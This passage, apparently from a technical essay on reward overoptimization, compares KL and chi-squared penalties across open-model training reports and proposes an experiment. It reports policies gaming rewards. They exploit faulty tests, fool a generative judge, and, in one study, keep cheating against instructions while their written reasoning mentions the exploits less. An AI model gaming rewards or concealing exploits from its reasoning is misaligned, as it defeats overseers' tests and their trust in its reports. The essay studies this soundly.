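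The coverage theory behind χPO gives the same answer by a different argument, because ten times as many comparisons also add 2.3 to log C at the same error. This agreement gives the rule some credibility, although neither theory has been tested on the KL at which the peak occurs. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peak's height. Their best-of-n search stopped at 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, and for M = 300,000 the rule gives a larger budget unless p is below about 1%.

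These studies varied the data, the proxy and the optimization method, but not the divergence. Their results help predict where a reverse KL run should stop, but do not show whether a chi-squared run would reach a higher peak.

### Training on learned rewards in practice

NVIDIA trained the models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) without a KL penalty, even when using a learned reward. It trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for about 800 steps against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. As another precaution, it used only prompts from the reward model's own data, because prompts unlike these often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It also removed mathematics prompts, which had lowered the score on a competition test by 2% in early experiments. Larger reward models were more robust to unusual responses, while smaller ones were more influenced by style.

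The results look partly like overoptimization. In this stage, one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, where a language model judges the answers. It fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions that a program can check. NVIDIA attributes this to the reward model favoring qualities that can conflict with strict instructions, and to the training prompts overlapping in meaning with the test's. A KL penalty might have reduced the drop on IFEval, but it would probably have reduced the gain on ArenaHard too.

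NVIDIA fixed the problem by changing the reward. Checking the instructions with a program wasn't enough, because a badly written summary got full marks as long as it was under 300 words. For this model, a response therefore got 0 if it broke any instruction. If it followed them all, it got 1 plus the reward model's score, with that score squeezed to between 0 and 1. The model's IFEval score rose to about 83. Like clipping, squeezing the score limits how much reward an exceptional rating can add, and it does so without penalizing drift.

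DeepSeek kept a KL penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and found that different kinds of task needed different penalty strengths. The usual k3 term, log u + 1/u − 1, acts like forward KL in training, an error that matters for the published comparisons. DeepSeek corrected it by multiplying the term by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the tokens.

1. Differentiating k3 itself gives g − g/u.
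2. The new factor also depends on π, and differentiating it adds g·(log u + 1/u − 1).
3. The sum is g·log u, and its average under π is the gradient of reverse KL.

The correction therefore turns the penalty into reverse KL at each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the uncorrected penalty could give unlimited weight to tokens that were much less likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, which made updates noisy and training unstable. If Laidlaw and colleagues' code followed their appendix, their KL runs lacked this correction.

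Reward models are changing as well. For open-ended tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment against a list of criteria for each prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from NVIDIA, uses one too, citing studies in which such models generalized better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduced the risk of reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy serves as its own judge, and training improves its judging along with its answers. No gold-model study covers a proxy that changes with the policy. Such a proxy might correct its mistakes as it improves, or share the policy's blind spots.

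Generative judges can be exploited too. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. The policy still learned to fool the judge, and its true reward collapsed. Both models were very small, so the result is weak evidence about strong judges.

The last stage of *DeepSeek-V4* still uses reverse KL, but to combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek first trains specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models. It then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists by minimizing a weighted sum of reverse KLs on responses that the final model generates. This stage has no reward to exploit, although the final model could inherit exploits that a specialist has learned. Because the specialists have already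 drifted from the original model, pulling the final model towards them doesn't limit its drift from the original.

Most measurements of how a penalty affects reward hacking come from research at a much smaller scale. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept the KL coefficient for a 1-billion-parameter summarizer. A stronger penalty kept the policy at lower KL but limited exploration. The paper's method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at moderate KL. This supports the view that uniform limits on drift can be improved on, but the method uses information about the reward model that no f-divergence uses.

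### Why divergences nearly coincide on pass-or-fail rewards

Developers have gone further in dropping the penalty on tasks where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics, and NVIDIA used none at any stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on two other families of open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, as further examples, and note that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve results. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets β to zero for mathematics and code but to 0.001 for chat with a learned reward. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert likewise teaches that program-checked and learned rewards call for different practices.

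This trend is weak evidence about chi-squared, because the choice of divergence hardly matters in theory when the reward is pass-or-fail. Under any f-divergence penalty, responses to a prompt with equal proxy rewards get the same optimal ratio u, so with a reward of 0 or 1, all passing responses share one ratio and all failing responses share another. The optimal policy for a prompt then depends only on its total probability of passing, so for a single prompt, switching divergence has the same effect as changing β. But all prompts share one β, so the divergence can still affect which prompts improve most.

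The mix of honest and dishonest passes is also the same under every divergence. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard coding problem honestly 1% of the time and passes by exploiting a faulty test another 4% of the time. Exploits are 80% of its passes, and they remain 80% at the optimum under any of these penalties, so a policy that learns to pass almost every time will cheat about 80% of the time. Partial credit and length penalties break the exact equivalence because they give the reward more than two values.

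*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that real training can move away from this fixed mix in either direction when checkers accept some wrong answers. In one setting, training reduced cheating on its own, and raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another, the share of exploits rose from 5% to 100% and accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero, so staying with the reference policy's mix would have been far better. The paper concludes that "KL is not a free defense". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not determine whether it moves towards correct answers. The same objection applies to a chi-squared penalty.

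Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave two open 32-billion-parameter models coding problems that they could solve less than 2% of the time. The instructions described flaws in the tests and asked the models not to exploit them, but the reward depended only on passing the tests. The models learned to exploit the flaws with or without a reverse KL penalty. With the penalty, their written reasoning mentioned the exploits less often, apparently because the penalty pulled the reasoning back towards the original model's while exploiting the flaws still earned reward.

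The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.02 and made up only about 2% to 3% of the loss, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the exploits. The team tested only reverse KL. Chi-squared penalizes most heavily the text that has become many times more likely, so it might suppress such reasoning even more. UK AISI also notes that the leading closed laboratories don't disclose whether they use a KL penalty, so reports on open models are the main evidence of current practice.

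### Will the difference shrink or grow?

Better reward models could make the choice of divergence irrelevant. In an ideal case in Aouad and colleagues' theory, the proxy reward of a response is exactly its expected gold reward given all the preference data. A policy's expected proxy and gold rewards are then equal. Since the reverse KL penalty is guaranteed to achieve the highest expected proxy reward at a given reverse KL, it also achieves the highest expected gold reward. The proxy can still be wrong about individual responses, as long as it doesn't systematically overrate those with little preference data.

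Real reward models fall short of this, and a larger model or more data doesn't guarantee it. But developers bring them closer by restricting the prompts, capping the scores or using a judge that reasons. The success of *Nemotron-Cascade* without any penalty suggests that a penalty may add little when the reward model is strong enough and the run is short enough.

Longer training has the opposite effect. Without a penalty, KL in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run that had reached 10 nats would take it to about 40. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, supporting those 30 extra nats would require about ten trillion times as many comparisons. The rule can't apply that literally to reinforcement learning, where much of the KL comes from harmless changes. Still, developers can add training steps far more easily than human judgements,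 and *DeepSeek-V3.2* already describes thousands of steps.

One small observation supports compressing high scores. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed towards low scores. If exceptional answers are that rare, a proxy score far above the usual range is more likely to be a mistake. However, they plotted only four prompts, and the gold scores came from another reward model.

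Overoptimization will probably get worse in agentic tasks, because an agent has many more ways to pass a test by cheating. This doesn't mean chi-squared will have a larger advantage, since many of these tasks have pass-or-fail rewards, for which the divergences nearly coincide, and their long transcripts make chi-squared hard to compute. The difference seems most likely to persist in long training runs on open-ended tasks, where a learned reward gives graded scores and new human labels are scarce.

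### An experiment that could decide

Testing this would take a larger version of the matched comparison described earlier, with people making the final judgement.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Penalties | Reverse KL; mixed chi-squared; reverse KL with the proxy capped at the 99th percentile of reference scores for each prompt; no penalty, with early stopping |
| Gradients | Subtract each penalty from the reward, so that every arm optimizes the divergence it names |
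| Policies | 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Proxies | Two, trained on 8,000 and 80,000 human comparisons |
| Tasks | Open-ended chat with a graded reward, and multi-step coding with visible tests for the reward and hidden tests as the gold standard |
| Drift | Reverse KL per response, and the 99th percentile of the log-ratio |
| Final judges | People who didn't label the proxies' training data |

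A gold model from another model family could still score every checkpoint cheaply, and those scores would give the full reward curves. Human raters would compare policies only near the peaks and at a few matched distances from the reference policy. Their choices would also show whether the gold model had failed to detect an exploit.

The 8-billion-parameter chat runs should provide most of the statistical evidence. Each penalized arm would use two seeds at each of eight coefficients to locate its peak, and every arm would then get ten new seeds at its best setting, for a total of 88 runs per proxy. Ten seeds are worth running because occasional failures matter. If one run in five exploits the reward, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' KL runs, ten seeds have an 89% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 67% for five.

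Suppose people prefer the chi-squared policies 52.5% of the time on average, and the true win rate varies between pairs of seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten pairs, an 80% chance of detecting this preference requires about 6,300 human comparisons, or 630 per pair. If the win rate didn't vary between pairs, about 3,100 would be enough. At 70 billion parameters, three seeds near the predicted best settings could show whether a large gap had disappeared, but they couldn't detect a small one.

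A chi-squared advantage at the peak would be evidence for the divergence if it also appeared with the larger proxy dataset and did not shrink between 8 and 70 billion parameters. If the capped reverse KL arm did as well as chi-squared, developers could get the benefit by limiting extreme scores and keep their existing penalty. If early stopping without a penalty matched all the others, the choice of divergence would make no practical difference for that reward model. On the coding tasks, theory predicts that the uncapped penalties will produce the same mix of honest solutions and exploits on each problem, so a consistent difference would have to come from the path training took.
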